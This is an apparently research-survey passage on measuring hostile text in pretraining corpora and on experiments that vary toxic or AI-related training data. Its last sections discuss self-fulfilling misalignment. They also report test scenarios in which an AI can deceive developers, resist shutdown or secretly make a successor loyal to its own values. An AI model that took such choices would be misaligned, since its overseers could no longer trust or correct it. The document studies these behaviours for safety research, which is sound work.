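The auditor gets the share of tokens by multiplying each page's weight by its length and by the number of times the page appears in the training mix. Visokay and colleagues' second weighting instead favours pages on sites that a person following links at random would often reach, so it suits a question about readers better than one about training. An audit should report shares of both pages and tokens, with and without pages that a detector identifies as AI-written.

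### Human coders and a language model

At least two people should code each page independently, and the auditor should report their agreement on each item in the codebook. Percent agreement is misleading for rare attitudes. Two coders who each marked a random 0.3% of pages as hostile would still agree on 99.4% of pages. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement and is interpreted like Cohen's kappa. The two experts who labelled 491 test pages for Mendu and colleagues reached 0.77, but those pages included far more harmful text than a random sample would.

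Hartmann and colleagues argue that disagreement between coders is information about a contested concept, so researchers should preserve it. For this audit, that would mean publishing each coder's answers and calculating results separately for each one. Readers should be able to see if one coder finds twice as much hostility toward humanity as another.

A language model can then apply the codebook to a million pages or more. Hartmann and colleagues recommend models with public weights and clearly numbered versions, so others can repeat the work after a company changes or withdraws its service.

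To estimate the model's errors, coders then label a new random sample from the same corpus without seeing the model's answers. The sample must not include pages used to train the model or improve its prompt. Visokay and colleagues found that their main detector caught 89.9% of fully AI-written English test texts, but only 72.5% when they excluded from the test the collection it had partly been trained on.

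A detector's error rate on one kind of text may not hold for another. Visokay and colleagues set their AI-text detectors to flag 1% of human-written test texts, but the main detector flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022. They could identify this higher error rate because almost no web text was AI-written then. No period of the web is known to be free of hostility, so an auditor of attitudes needs people to read pages to find the false alarms.

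A second language model cannot replace the human coders either, because both models may make the same mistakes. For example, a commercial detector from the same company missed 36% of the AI-written texts that the main detector had missed, but only 4% of those the main detector had caught.

### Correcting the flagged share

An auditor who knows a classifier's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the share of pages it flags to the true share:

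true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. The hypothetical classifier used earlier had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and flagged 2.234% of pages. The correction gives (0.02234 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.98 − 1), which is 0.00234/0.78, or 0.30%.

A small error in the specificity changes this result a lot. If the specificity is really 97.9%, the true share is 0.17%. At 97.7%, the formula gives a negative number, so the assumed error rates and the flagged share cannot all be right. To measure the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, coders would have to check the classifier's labels on about 75,000 harmless pages. Errors in the sensitivity matter less. If the sensitivity were 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise only to 0.34%.

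A weak classifier also makes the denominator small, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction then becomes unstable. With a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 98%, the denominator is 0.28, so any error in the numerator is multiplied by 3.6.

The sensitivity must also be measured on the same unit as the flagged share. A classifier might catch 80% of hostile sentences but a different proportion of hostile pages, since one flagged sentence can be enough to flag a page. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check other AI systems' conversations, had this mismatch and therefore treats its corrected figures as rough. In one batch the checking model flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the true share from a count of zero. An audit that flags no hostility toward humanity would therefore not show that there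 is none.

An audit should report the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The researchers recalculated each estimate 10,000 times, with a new random selection of papers and slightly different error rates each time, and set negative results to zero. Their specificity of 96.8% came from only 94 examples, which would be too few to measure something found on three pages in a thousand.

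### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to correct for a classifier's errors without estimating its sensitivity and specificity separately. The auditor takes the share of a very large sample that the classifier flags and subtracts the classifier's average error on a smaller sample that people have labelled.

Suppose coders find 31 hostile pages in a random sample of 10,000, and the classifier flags 225 pages in the same sample. The classifier has overcounted by 194 pages, or 1.94 percentage points. Subtracting that from the flagged share of 2.234% in the large sample gives a corrected estimate of 0.294% hostile pages.

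The basic method assumes that both samples come from the same population and that the classifier was not trained on the hand-labelled pages. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023) adapts the method for researchers who need to use the same labelled pages to train a classifier and to correct it.

When a classifier is inaccurate, the method can give a less precise answer than the hand-labelled pages alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting how much the classifier counts:

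estimate = hostile share of the hand-labelled sample + λ × (flagged share of the large sample − flagged share of the hand-labelled sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 removes the classifier's influence. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the classifier is biased. In the example, the best λ is about 0.11 because most of the flags are wrong. The estimate is then 0.31% + 0.11 × (2.234% − 2.25%), or 0.308%, which is almost the same as the hand-labelled share.

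### How many pages people have to read

Estimating a prevalence p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, requires a sample of 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d² pages. If 0.3% of pages are hostile and the margin is 0.05 percentage points, the sample must have about 46,000 pages, about 138 of them hostile.

A classifier can reduce that number if the auditor uses it to choose which pages people read. Coders read one random sample of the pages it flagged and another of the pages it did not. In the example, 10.7% of the flagged pages and 0.061% of the others are really hostile. The prevalence is therefore 2.234% × 10.7% + 97.766% × 0.061%, or 0.30%.

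The table compares the methods for the same prevalence and margin, with a classifier that catches 80% of hostile pages. The comparison assumes that the human labels are perfect and that the classifier has labelled enough pages that chance hardly affects the share it flags. The middle three rows follow from formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

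| Method | Pages to read if specificity is 98% | Pages to read if specificity is 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 46,000 | 46,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 506,000 | 36,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 310,000 | 25,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 42,000 | 20,000 |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged pages | 15,000 | 10,000 |

If the classifier's specificity is 98%, two of the methods need many times more reading than not using the classifier at all. Sampling flagged and unflagged pages separately needs the least reading with either classifier. With the weaker one, coders would read about 3,300 flagged pages, plus 11,600 unflagged pages to look for hostile ones that the classifier missed. At two minutes a page, these roughly 15,000 pages would take each coder 500 hours, which is expensive but feasible.

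Real audits would need more pages than this because pages from the same site tend to resemble one another. Ten pages from one forum therefore provide less information than ten from different forums. If the auditor takes six pages from each site and the correlation between pages from the same site is 0.1, the sample has to be 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 times as large.

Coders' mistakes can also distort the count. If coders wrongly labelled only 0.2% of harmless pages as hostile, a random sample of 46,000 pages would have about 92 false cases alongside the 138 real ones. Another coder should therefore check every page labelled hostile and a sample of the rest.

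Hostility toward humanity as a whole is probably much rarer than 0.3%. If coders read 46,000 randomly chosen pages and found no examples of it, the true share could still be as high as 0.0065%, or about 24,000 pages in a corpus the size of C4.

### Open corpora and tools

An audit is easiest to check if anyone can download the corpus. Two good candidates are Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, and its successor Dolma 3, which the institute used to train Olmo 3. For a question about training, the auditor should sample from the final mix instead of the larger pool it was drawn from.

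Elazar and colleagues published WIMBD, the software from their study, which can count and search text in very large corpora. It can total the pages and tokens from each website, which would help an auditor group sites for sampling. It can also find exact duplicates, which make up about half of the documents in RedPajama, an open reproduction of the first Llama model's training data. Coders would need to read a duplicated text only once, but the auditor should count every copy that the model trains on.

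Infini-gram, another open tool, counts exact phrases of any length in corpora of trillions of tokens. Searches for "humanity" or "the human race" would quickly produce examples for the codebook and pages to oversample. These searches alone can't measure prevalence, because they would miss a teacher who refers to humans as "we" or a commenter who writes "most people", and would count quotations along with sincere statements.

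### Hostile, kind, indifferent or silent

Most pages express no attitude toward humanity, and coders should label them silent. Silence differs from indifference, which is an attitude ("If we all died out tomorrow, so what?"), and from a neutral mention ("Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes").

Many pages, such as recipes, product pages and timetables, express no attitude toward humanity. If an auditor counted them as indifferent, almost any corpus would seem mostly indifferent. Leaving them out without reporting how many there are would be just as misleading. A corpus of a million pages in which 20 express hostility toward humanity and 10 express goodwill would then seem mostly hostile.

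An invented result for 100,000 pages shows how an auditor could report these categories. Each page appears once, under the strongest attitude it endorses.

| What the page expresses about humanity | Pages |
|---|---|
| Nothing (silent) | 98,000 |
| A neutral mention | 1,200 |
| A favourable judgment only | 250 |
| An unfavourable judgment only | 300 |
| A wish for humanity to do well | 200 |
| A wish for humanity to suffer harm | 20 |
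| A wish for humanity to die out without violence | 10 |
| Indifference to what happens to humanity | 20 |

"Hostile", "kind" and "indifferent" describe what a writer wants for people, so the verdict should depend on the last four rows. A reasonable rule is to call a corpus mostly kind if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of those pages that wish humanity well is above 50%. The same test would apply to "mostly hostile" and "mostly indifferent", and a corpus that met none of the three would be called mixed. Here 200 of the 250 pages, or 80%, wish humanity well. The interval is about 75% to 85% if the pages are a simple random sample, so the expressed attitude is mostly kind. The auditor should add that this describes only 0.25% of the pages, and that unfavourable judgments of humanity are slightly more common than favourable ones.

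The threshold of one half is a convention, and the auditor should choose it before seeing the results. The verdict could also change if the auditor counts tokens instead of pages, for instance if the hostile pages are long manifestos. In that case, the auditor should report both verdicts.

The auditor should make a separate table for attitudes toward individuals and groups, which are probably far more common than attitudes toward humanity as a whole. Someone who comforts a widow, for example, expresses goodwill toward one person but no attitude toward humanity. The auditor should also report how much of the text that expresses no attitude toward humanity is instructional, since instructional text still helps its readers.

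## Experiments that vary the share of hostile text

To find out how hostile text affects a model, researchers train otherwise identical models on different amounts of it and compare their behaviour. Base models trained on more toxic text generally produced more offensive output. After post-training, however, models trained on a moderate amount of toxic text were sometimes less offensive than models trained on almost none. These experiments measured toxicity or stereotypes rather than ill will toward people.

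### Removing toxic pages

Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on several versions of C4. To make the filtered versions, they took C4 without its "bad words" filter and removed every document that Perspective scored above a chosen threshold. Each model then completed prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and from a set about gender, race and religion. The team also trained each model to recognise toxic language and tested how well it did. The table gives changes relative to a model trained on the unfiltered text.

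| Documents removed from C4 | Share of data removed | Change in toxic output | Change in recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 2.3% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 5.1% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 14.2% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 24.2% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 39.2% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Scores below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 7.8% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

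Removing the most toxic 2.3% of the data did not change the output. The next filter reduced toxic output by 9%, but most of that reduction was on prompts about gender, race and religion, where the two models' margins of error overlap. The large reductions required removing between a seventh and two fifths of the corpus. Pages that promote hate or violence make up only about 0.3% of C4, so they were at most about one eightieth of what the filter at 0.5 removed. Most of that filter's effect probably came from removing other text, such as swearing and sexual content.

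Removing the least toxic documents raised toxic output by 15.6%. Removing Wikipedia from The Pile raised it by 4.2%, although Wikipedia is only 2.1% of that corpus. A model's tone may therefore depend more on the whole mix than on a few extreme pages.

Filtering out toxic text made the models worse at recognising toxicity. Models trained on C4's higher-quality documents produced 7% to 11% more toxic output, though most of them recognised toxicity slightly better. But removing the highest-quality documents also raised toxic output, by 9.7%, so some of these changes may be chance differences between training runs.

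### Adding posts from 4chan

Longpre and colleagues' results seem to leave developers with a choice between a less toxic model and one that understands toxicity better. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suspected that this trade-off would change after post-training. They trained Olmo models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with few restrictions on what people post. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and kept the amount of C4 the same, so having less C4 could not explain a change in behaviour. They trained two models on each mix, with different random seeds.

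The team tested the models by having them continue 3,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about 13 groups, including ethnic minorities and disabled people. Perspective scored the continuations, and the results are on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means more toxic. With 10% 4chan text in the training data, the base model's score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

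The team then post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers.

| 4chan share | ToxiGen, after fine-tuning | RealToxicityPrompts, after fine-tuning | ToxiGen, after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
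| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

DPO hardly changed the model trained on C4 alone, but it cut the 10% model's toxicity scores by almost half on one test and by more than two thirds on the other. Supervised fine-tuning gave differences in the same direction, but they are too small to mean much without margins of error, which the published table doesn't include. The fine-tuning examples were general instructions and exchanges about code, which may explain why they reduced toxicity so little.

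A simple instruction to be respectful also worked better on the 10% model, reducing its ToxiGen score to 29.1, compared with 32.1 for the model trained on C4 alone.

The largest differences came from steering, a technique that changes a model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers found a direction in that activity that corresponds to toxicity and shifted the activity away from it in 30 places. Weak steering lowered the 10% model's ToxiGen score to 16.3, compared with 36.3 for the model without 4chan text. The two models still predicted ordinary web text about equally well.

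Stronger steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a fair comparison requires models with similar prediction losses. The 10% model with medium steering and the C4 model with strong steering had similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). The 10% model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage therefore holds on ToxiGen, but depends on the strength of steering on RealToxicityPrompts.

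According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the team that built Llama 3 detected toxic text without removing it and used the information at a later stage.

### A more separable representation of toxicity

Li and colleagues explain their result by how models store concepts. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists. A model has to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap. If the direction for toxicity nearly coincides with the direction for a harmless subject, a developer can't suppress toxicity without also damaging the model's representation of that subject.

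The team measures a concept's *entanglement* as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's direction. The cosine is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. With N concepts in M dimensions, the greatest entanglement among the concepts is at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)).

To see how entanglement depends on the training data, the researchers trained tiny models with four dimensions on artificial sequences containing 12 features. The lower limit on entanglement for models of this size is √(8/44), or 0.43, but the common features averaged about 0.8. Rare features were more entangled, but their entanglement fell sharply toward that average as the researchers added examples of them. By analogy, a model that sees very little toxic text may not form a distinct concept of it.

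The team looked for the same effect in the 1-billion-parameter models. They used a simple classifier on each of a model's 384 attention heads, components that combine information from different parts of a text, to try to predict whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. On average, the classifiers were slightly more accurate, by about one percentage point, in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the model trained without it. But the model trained on 4chan text also had more heads with high accuracy, which are the ones steering uses.

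This supports the explanation without confirming it. The models got steadily better at detecting toxicity as the 4chan share rose, but steering worked best at 10% and less well above that. A clearer concept of toxicity therefore cannot be the only thing that affects steering, and perhaps a model trained on too much abusive text becomes harder to steer. Nobody varied the clarity of the concept while keeping the training text the same, which would test the explanation directly.

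In an earlier paper, *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, Park and Rudzicz (2022) used toxic text to make a model less toxic. They further trained a copy of GPT-2 on the most toxic documents in a sample of OpenWebText, then compared its word probabilities with those of another copy. When a word had a higher probability in the toxic copy, they multiplied its probability in the other copy by e^(−100d), where d is the difference. A word with a probability of 5% in the toxic copy and 2% in the other would keep only e^(−3), or about 5%, of its original probability.

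On 1,225 especially difficult openings, ordinary GPT-2 wrote toxic continuations 38.9% of the time. The rate was 29.5% with the warning signal, 11.2% with extra training on the least toxic 5% of documents, and 5.8% with both. The warning-signal method keeps the toxic knowledge in a separate model, whereas Li and colleagues put it into the model that people would use.

### One forum, small models and one grader

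The models in the 4chan experiment are small by current standards. They trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining text for Olmo 3. There appears to be no replication with much larger models, and scale could change the result in either direction. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (2025) cites several studies in which smaller models often produced less toxic text, so toxic data might harm a large base model more. But a large model also has more dimensions for representing concepts separately, so it may need less toxic text to form a clear concept of toxicity.

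Using a single forum is a more serious limitation. Posts on 4chan have their own slang and format, and a model could learn them as one recognisable style that post-training then suppresses. Hateful text elsewhere on the web includes calm essays, news comments and religious tracts, which share no style. The experiment also lacked a comparison corpus of equally informal but friendly posts. Some of the improvement could therefore come from training on conversation of any kind, since C4 consists mostly of finished web pages.

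Not every 4chan post is abusive. If only half of the added 4chan text was toxic, the 10% mix contained 5% toxic text, and each percentage point of toxic text would have twice the effect it seems to have.

Perspective scored every continuation, so a model that had only learned to avoid slurs could get a low score. Li and colleagues also cite research in which DPO left the mechanisms that produce toxic output in place and only bypassed them, so a small change to the model's internal activity could bring the toxicity back. A low score after DPO is therefore stronger evidence of what the model usually writes than of whether it has lost the tendency to write toxic text.

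*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce toxicity by editing a model's internal representations directly. Its tests include further training to see whether the toxicity returns, but not larger assistant models.

### Rewriting toxic text

Developers can also rewrite toxic passages, which keeps their information in the corpus. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, compared rewriting with removal by pretraining small models from scratch. Their corpus has about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old might have heard, and includes children's books and speech addressed to children. Their classifiers still marked 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful.

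In one version of the corpus, a Llama model rewrote those sentences politely while preserving their meaning. A second version left them out. A third left out the same number of harmless sentences, to check whether shrinking the corpus alone changed the result. The team then tested how often each model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite.

Removing the toxic sentences clearly reduced this bias, and by more than removing harmless ones did. Rewriting the toxic sentences had little effect. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the Llama model may have brought its own biases into the corpus. Another possible reason is that a polite version of a prejudiced sentence still contains the stereotype. For example, "Those filthy people will rob you" might become "Members of that community are often dishonest."

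Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, report better results for rewriting, but with a different measure. They had a language model rewrite a collection of hate speech, using a small model trained on that collection to identify words to avoid. They generated several versions of each text and kept the one that best combined low toxicity with similarity to the original. They then trained GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, further on the rewritten texts. The share of openings for which it produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 42% to 18%.

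That experiment started from models that had already finished pretraining, so it can't show what would happen if they had never seen the original text. It also used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the rewritten versions and to grade the models, so some of the improvement may be specific to that classifier. Because the method is designed to preserve meaning, it is better suited to removing rude wording than ill will.

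*IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which individual tokens in the training data contribute most to toxic output and reduces their influence during training. The paper reports up to ten times less toxicity than in untreated models. It also found that standard methods for tracing a model's behaviour to whole training records were ineffective at finding harmful records. If so, counting toxic documents may be a poor way to predict how toxic a model will be.

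### What natural levels imply

The 4chan experiment used much larger shares of hostile text than the audits found on the web. A straight line between the base models' results at 0% and 10% gives a rough estimate of the effect at natural levels. On that line, each percentage point of 4chan text adds 0.81 points on ToxiGen and 1.49 on RealToxicityPrompts, so a share of 0.3% would add about 0.2 and 0.4 points. After DPO, a line between the results at 0% and 5% implies that the same share would lower the scores by about 0.3 and 0.6 points. Changes this small would be hard to tell from chance differences between training runs.

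These lines start from a corpus that already contains hateful text. The 0.3% estimate comes from C4 itself, which Li and colleagues treat as almost free of toxic text. Their model without 4chan posts therefore probably trained on hateful pages at about the natural level, and the line predicts the effect of adding another 0.3%. Measuring the effect of the first 0.3% would require a model trained on text with the hateful pages removed.

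The relationship may not be linear. In the experiment with tiny models, the first additional examples of a rare feature reduced its entanglement the most. If large models behave the same way, a little toxic text could be enough for them to learn what toxicity is. The filtering results from Longpre and colleagues suggest instead that removing a small, extreme part of the corpus changes little, because so much milder toxic text remains.

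Experiments with text meant to make models safer also suggest that effects do not grow in a straight line with the amount of text. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that received safety-related text late in pretraining with models that received ordinary web text, and measures how much of their tendency to refuse harmful requests they had lost after post-training. One pass through 219 million tokens of safety text gave 71% to 103% of the benefit of 500 million tokens, depending on the test. The 500 million tokens were the same text repeated, so the result mainly suggests that repetition adds little, and new text might have added more.

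It is also unclear whether the effect on a model depends on the share of hostile text or its absolute amount. If hateful pages are average in length, the 0.3% of FineWeb that is hateful amounts to 45 billion of its 15 trillion tokens. That is more than all the text in any of Li and colleagues' training runs, and about eight times the amount of 4chan text in their most toxic mix. A model trained on FineWeb is therefore exposed to far more hate than their 5% model was, even though hate makes up a much smaller share of its training data.

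The amount of hostile text may matter as well as its share, because a model needs a certain number of examples to learn an unusual pattern and doesn't necessarily forget it when trained on more unrelated text. Li and colleagues cite research that links how clearly a model represents a factual relation to how often the relation appears in its pretraining data. Their own experiment cannot separate the effect of share from the effect of amount, because they added 4chan text to a fixed amount of C4, which raised both. If amount matters more, the estimate of a few tenths of a point could be much too low for a large model.

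### An experiment that would measure ill will

Even a precise version of this estimate would cover only offensive output. To find out whether hostile text makes a model less caring toward people, researchers would have to vary hostility in the training text separately from rudeness and test how the model behaves.

They could start with several thousand passages and write each in four versions, which a language model could draft and people would check. For a passage about refugees moving into a street, the versions might be:

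| | Polite | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | "For the good of the street, the council should house them elsewhere." | "Get that scum off our street." |
| Friendly | "They have had a hard journey, and we should help them settle in." | "Get the poor bastards a bloody kettle, they've had nothing hot since Tuesday." |

Each version would go into an otherwise identical pretraining corpus. The rest of the corpus would have to be as free of hateful pages as careful reading could make it. Another set of passages would express attitudes toward humanity as a whole, since a model trained on hostility toward refugees might learn nothing about humans in general.

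The researchers could separate the effect of the share of hostile text from the effect of its amount by training models on corpora of 20 billion and 200 billion tokens. If hostile text made up 3% of the smaller corpus and 0.3% of the larger one, each would contain 600 million tokens of it. If the models then behaved alike, the amount would matter more than the share.

The tests should then give the models a chance to help or harm people in situations unlike the training passages, where helping has a drawback. For example, a model managing repairs for a block of flats, told to keep spending low, could find a report that a boiler may be leaking carbon monoxide. It could pay for an inspection, warn the tenants, or file the report and say nothing. People who did not know which corpus a model had trained on would judge its decisions. The researchers would test the models before and after identical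 post-training and repeat every training run several times.

If the polite but hostile passages led to worse decisions while Perspective scores stayed low, toxicity experiments would have missed the more important effect. The amount of hostile text would be a poor predictor of how a model treats people if only the rude passages had an effect and they changed only the wording.

The models would need to be larger than those in the 4chan experiment, which answered only 31% to 33% of questions correctly on an exam where guessing gives 25%. Models that weak might fail to help the tenants simply because they couldn't interpret the report. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in under 12 hours on 16 high-end processors. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens would take roughly 50 to 70 times as much computing, and a large laboratory could do dozens of such runs.

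## AI characters in the training text

Most of the hostile or kind text on the web is about how people treat one another. A much smaller amount describes how AI systems treat people, in films, novels, news reports and essays about the dangers of AI. This text could matter out of proportion to its volume, because developers tell their models that they are AI assistants. In one pretraining experiment, adding about 1% of text about well-behaved AIs greatly changed which actions small models chose in scenarios about AI. The effects were much weaker in a later trial on a larger model.

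### Why a small amount of text could matter

When a base model continues a Victorian nurse's diary, the most relevant training text is about nursing and Victorian life, however rare that text is in the corpus. Likewise, when the prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the most relevant text is about AI. Before 2022, that text was more likely to be about voice assistants, factory robots or fictional computers such as HAL 9000, which murders astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Hardly any of it showed a language model helping somebody with homework.

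Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, argued that predictions about AI could help bring about what they predict. In this literature, an AI is *misaligned* if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting a shutdown. Turner's hypothesis of *self-fulfilling misalignment* is that training a model to predict essays about powerful AIs with bad goals makes it more likely to adopt such goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale, and then persuade a company to try them on a large one. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as saying the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

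*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how AI characters in the training text could affect a model's behavior. In its account, a model learns to simulate many kinds of character during pretraining, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper recommends adding good AI characters to the training data. But the Assistant could also draw on human characters, such as patient teachers and librarians, so text about AI may not be the main influence on it.

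### What the 9.30% figure covers

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built a blocklist to remove text about AI and about menacing non-human minds from the DCLM corpus. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, apparently by token count, since 453.5 billion of 500 billion tokens remained after filtering.

The share of documents the blocklist flags is not the share with hostile AI characters, because its terms can also match other text. Some of the 685 terms flag a document on their own. These include the names of fictional villains such as Skynet, but also the names of AI companies and general terms such as "LLM" and "transformer", so a repair manual for an electrical transformer would presumably be flagged. A document is also flagged if it contains, anywhere in its text, both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word from another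 list, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals". One of the most frequent pairs is "agents" and "risk", which could easily appear in an insurance agent's advice on flooding.

Tice and colleagues deliberately made their filter too broad. They labelled 529 documents, of which 230 described misaligned AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people. They aimed to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. One flagged document is a podcast transcript, mostly an advertisement for a networking course, in which a guest remarks that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any equally intelligent species.

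An appendix sorts the flags by the rule that triggered them. Most came from an intelligent entity paired with a negative word, and the next largest group from general AI terms. The breakdown doesn't show whether a flagged document contains an AI character or how that character treats people. The share of text with hostile AIs is probably far below 9.30%, but nobody appears to have estimated it. An auditor could estimate it by labelling a random sample of the flagged documents.

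### Friendly and hostile AIs in fiction

There also appears to be no count of friendly and hostile AIs across fiction. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) offers only the impression that most shows about AI failure follow the pattern of *The Terminator*, in which an AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. That impression covers only shows about AI failure, so it excludes loyal robots such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars*.

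An AI that harms people in a story may not be hostile to them. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, an AI imprisons humanity to end conflict, and the robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" have the same goal. These machines take away people's freedom to keep them safe. Classifying AI characters only by whether they wish people harm would group these machines with the friendly ones, so a count would also need to record whether the characters respect people's choices. In the 2013 film *Her*, AI assistants form unexpected intimate relationships with many people, who mostly change for the better.

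*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) comes closer to a count. It classifies decisions made by AIs in books, films and television, and labels 12.0% of them "deceptive". One example is Epsilon, an AI in John Scalzi's novel *The Android's Dream* that hides its existence from other AIs, which is deceptive but not hostile to humans. The collection also includes non-fiction, and takes another example, Facebook's ranking of posts, from Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. The 12.0% therefore doesn't measure the share of hostile characters, and it isn't limited to fiction.

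Even an accurate count of AI characters would not show how much of the training text is about each one, because a famous film leads to thousands of reviews, plot summaries and jokes, while an obscure novel may have a single page about it. If half of all fictional AIs were kind, the web could still have far more text about Skynet than about any of the kind ones.

### News about AI

In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, along with 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. They searched for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "chatbot" and "autonomous vehicle", then used an algorithm to find recurring subjects in the text around those terms.

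The subjects are mixed. The newspapers covered dystopia, misinformation and campaigns against autonomous weapons, but also smart speakers, customer service and robot-assisted surgery. The Twitter posts covered existential risk and killer robots, as well as cancer treatment and vacuum cleaners. On the whole, newspapers gave relatively more attention to components such as smart-home devices, and Twitter posts to issues such as European law.

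This analysis sorts text by subject rather than tone, but Anthis and colleagues cite an earlier study by Fast and Horvitz that measured sentiment in 30 years of *New York Times* coverage of AI. The study found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare.

News coverage of AI can be negative without portraying AIs as hostile. An article about police misusing facial recognition, for example, criticises the police, and the software in it has no attitude toward anyone. One professional interviewed by Anthis and colleagues, a member of an AI ethics committee, blamed harmful uses on "the person who gave the order".

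The newspaper articles averaged 789 words, of which 84 were within two sentences of a search term. If documents on the blocklist were similar, about a tenth of their text would be near a mention of AI, or roughly 1% of the corpus. Web pages may differ from newspaper articles, so this is a rough estimate of how much a whole-document filter overstates the amount of text about AI.

Nobody appears to have measured whether frightening stories about AI are copied, quoted and discussed on other sites more than hopeful ones. Some people worry that alarming stories spread further and so take up too much of the training data. The Upworthy headline experiments that Robertson and colleagues analysed only partly support this, because negative words drew more clicks but words associated with fear drew fewer. Clicks also add no text to a corpus. A frightening article with a million readers is still one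 page, and it takes up more of the corpus only if people copy it, quote it or argue with it on other sites.

### Four models and two sets of questions

Tice and colleagues tested Turner's hypothesis by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For another, the researchers replaced the flagged documents with repeats of other documents. The remaining two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the misaligned or the aligned action. Language models wrote them as news articles, research papers, science fiction passages, film summaries and other kinds of text.

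The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the scenarios from articles and podcasts about AI safety and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the scenarios based on articles and podcasts, with almost 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

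| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% text about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% text about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would score 50%. The unfiltered model scored close to that. The model trained on misaligned examples scored 51%, so even thousands of documents about each scenario did not make it reliably choose the misaligned action. The added text had no harmful effect on answers to the textbook questions.

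The text about aligned AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. This shows that the model did not just memorise particular scenarios, but the textbook questions have the same format and author as the others and cover similar risks, such as deception and power-seeking. They don't measure how the model would behave during a long task with real tools, which models of this size can't do well enough to test.

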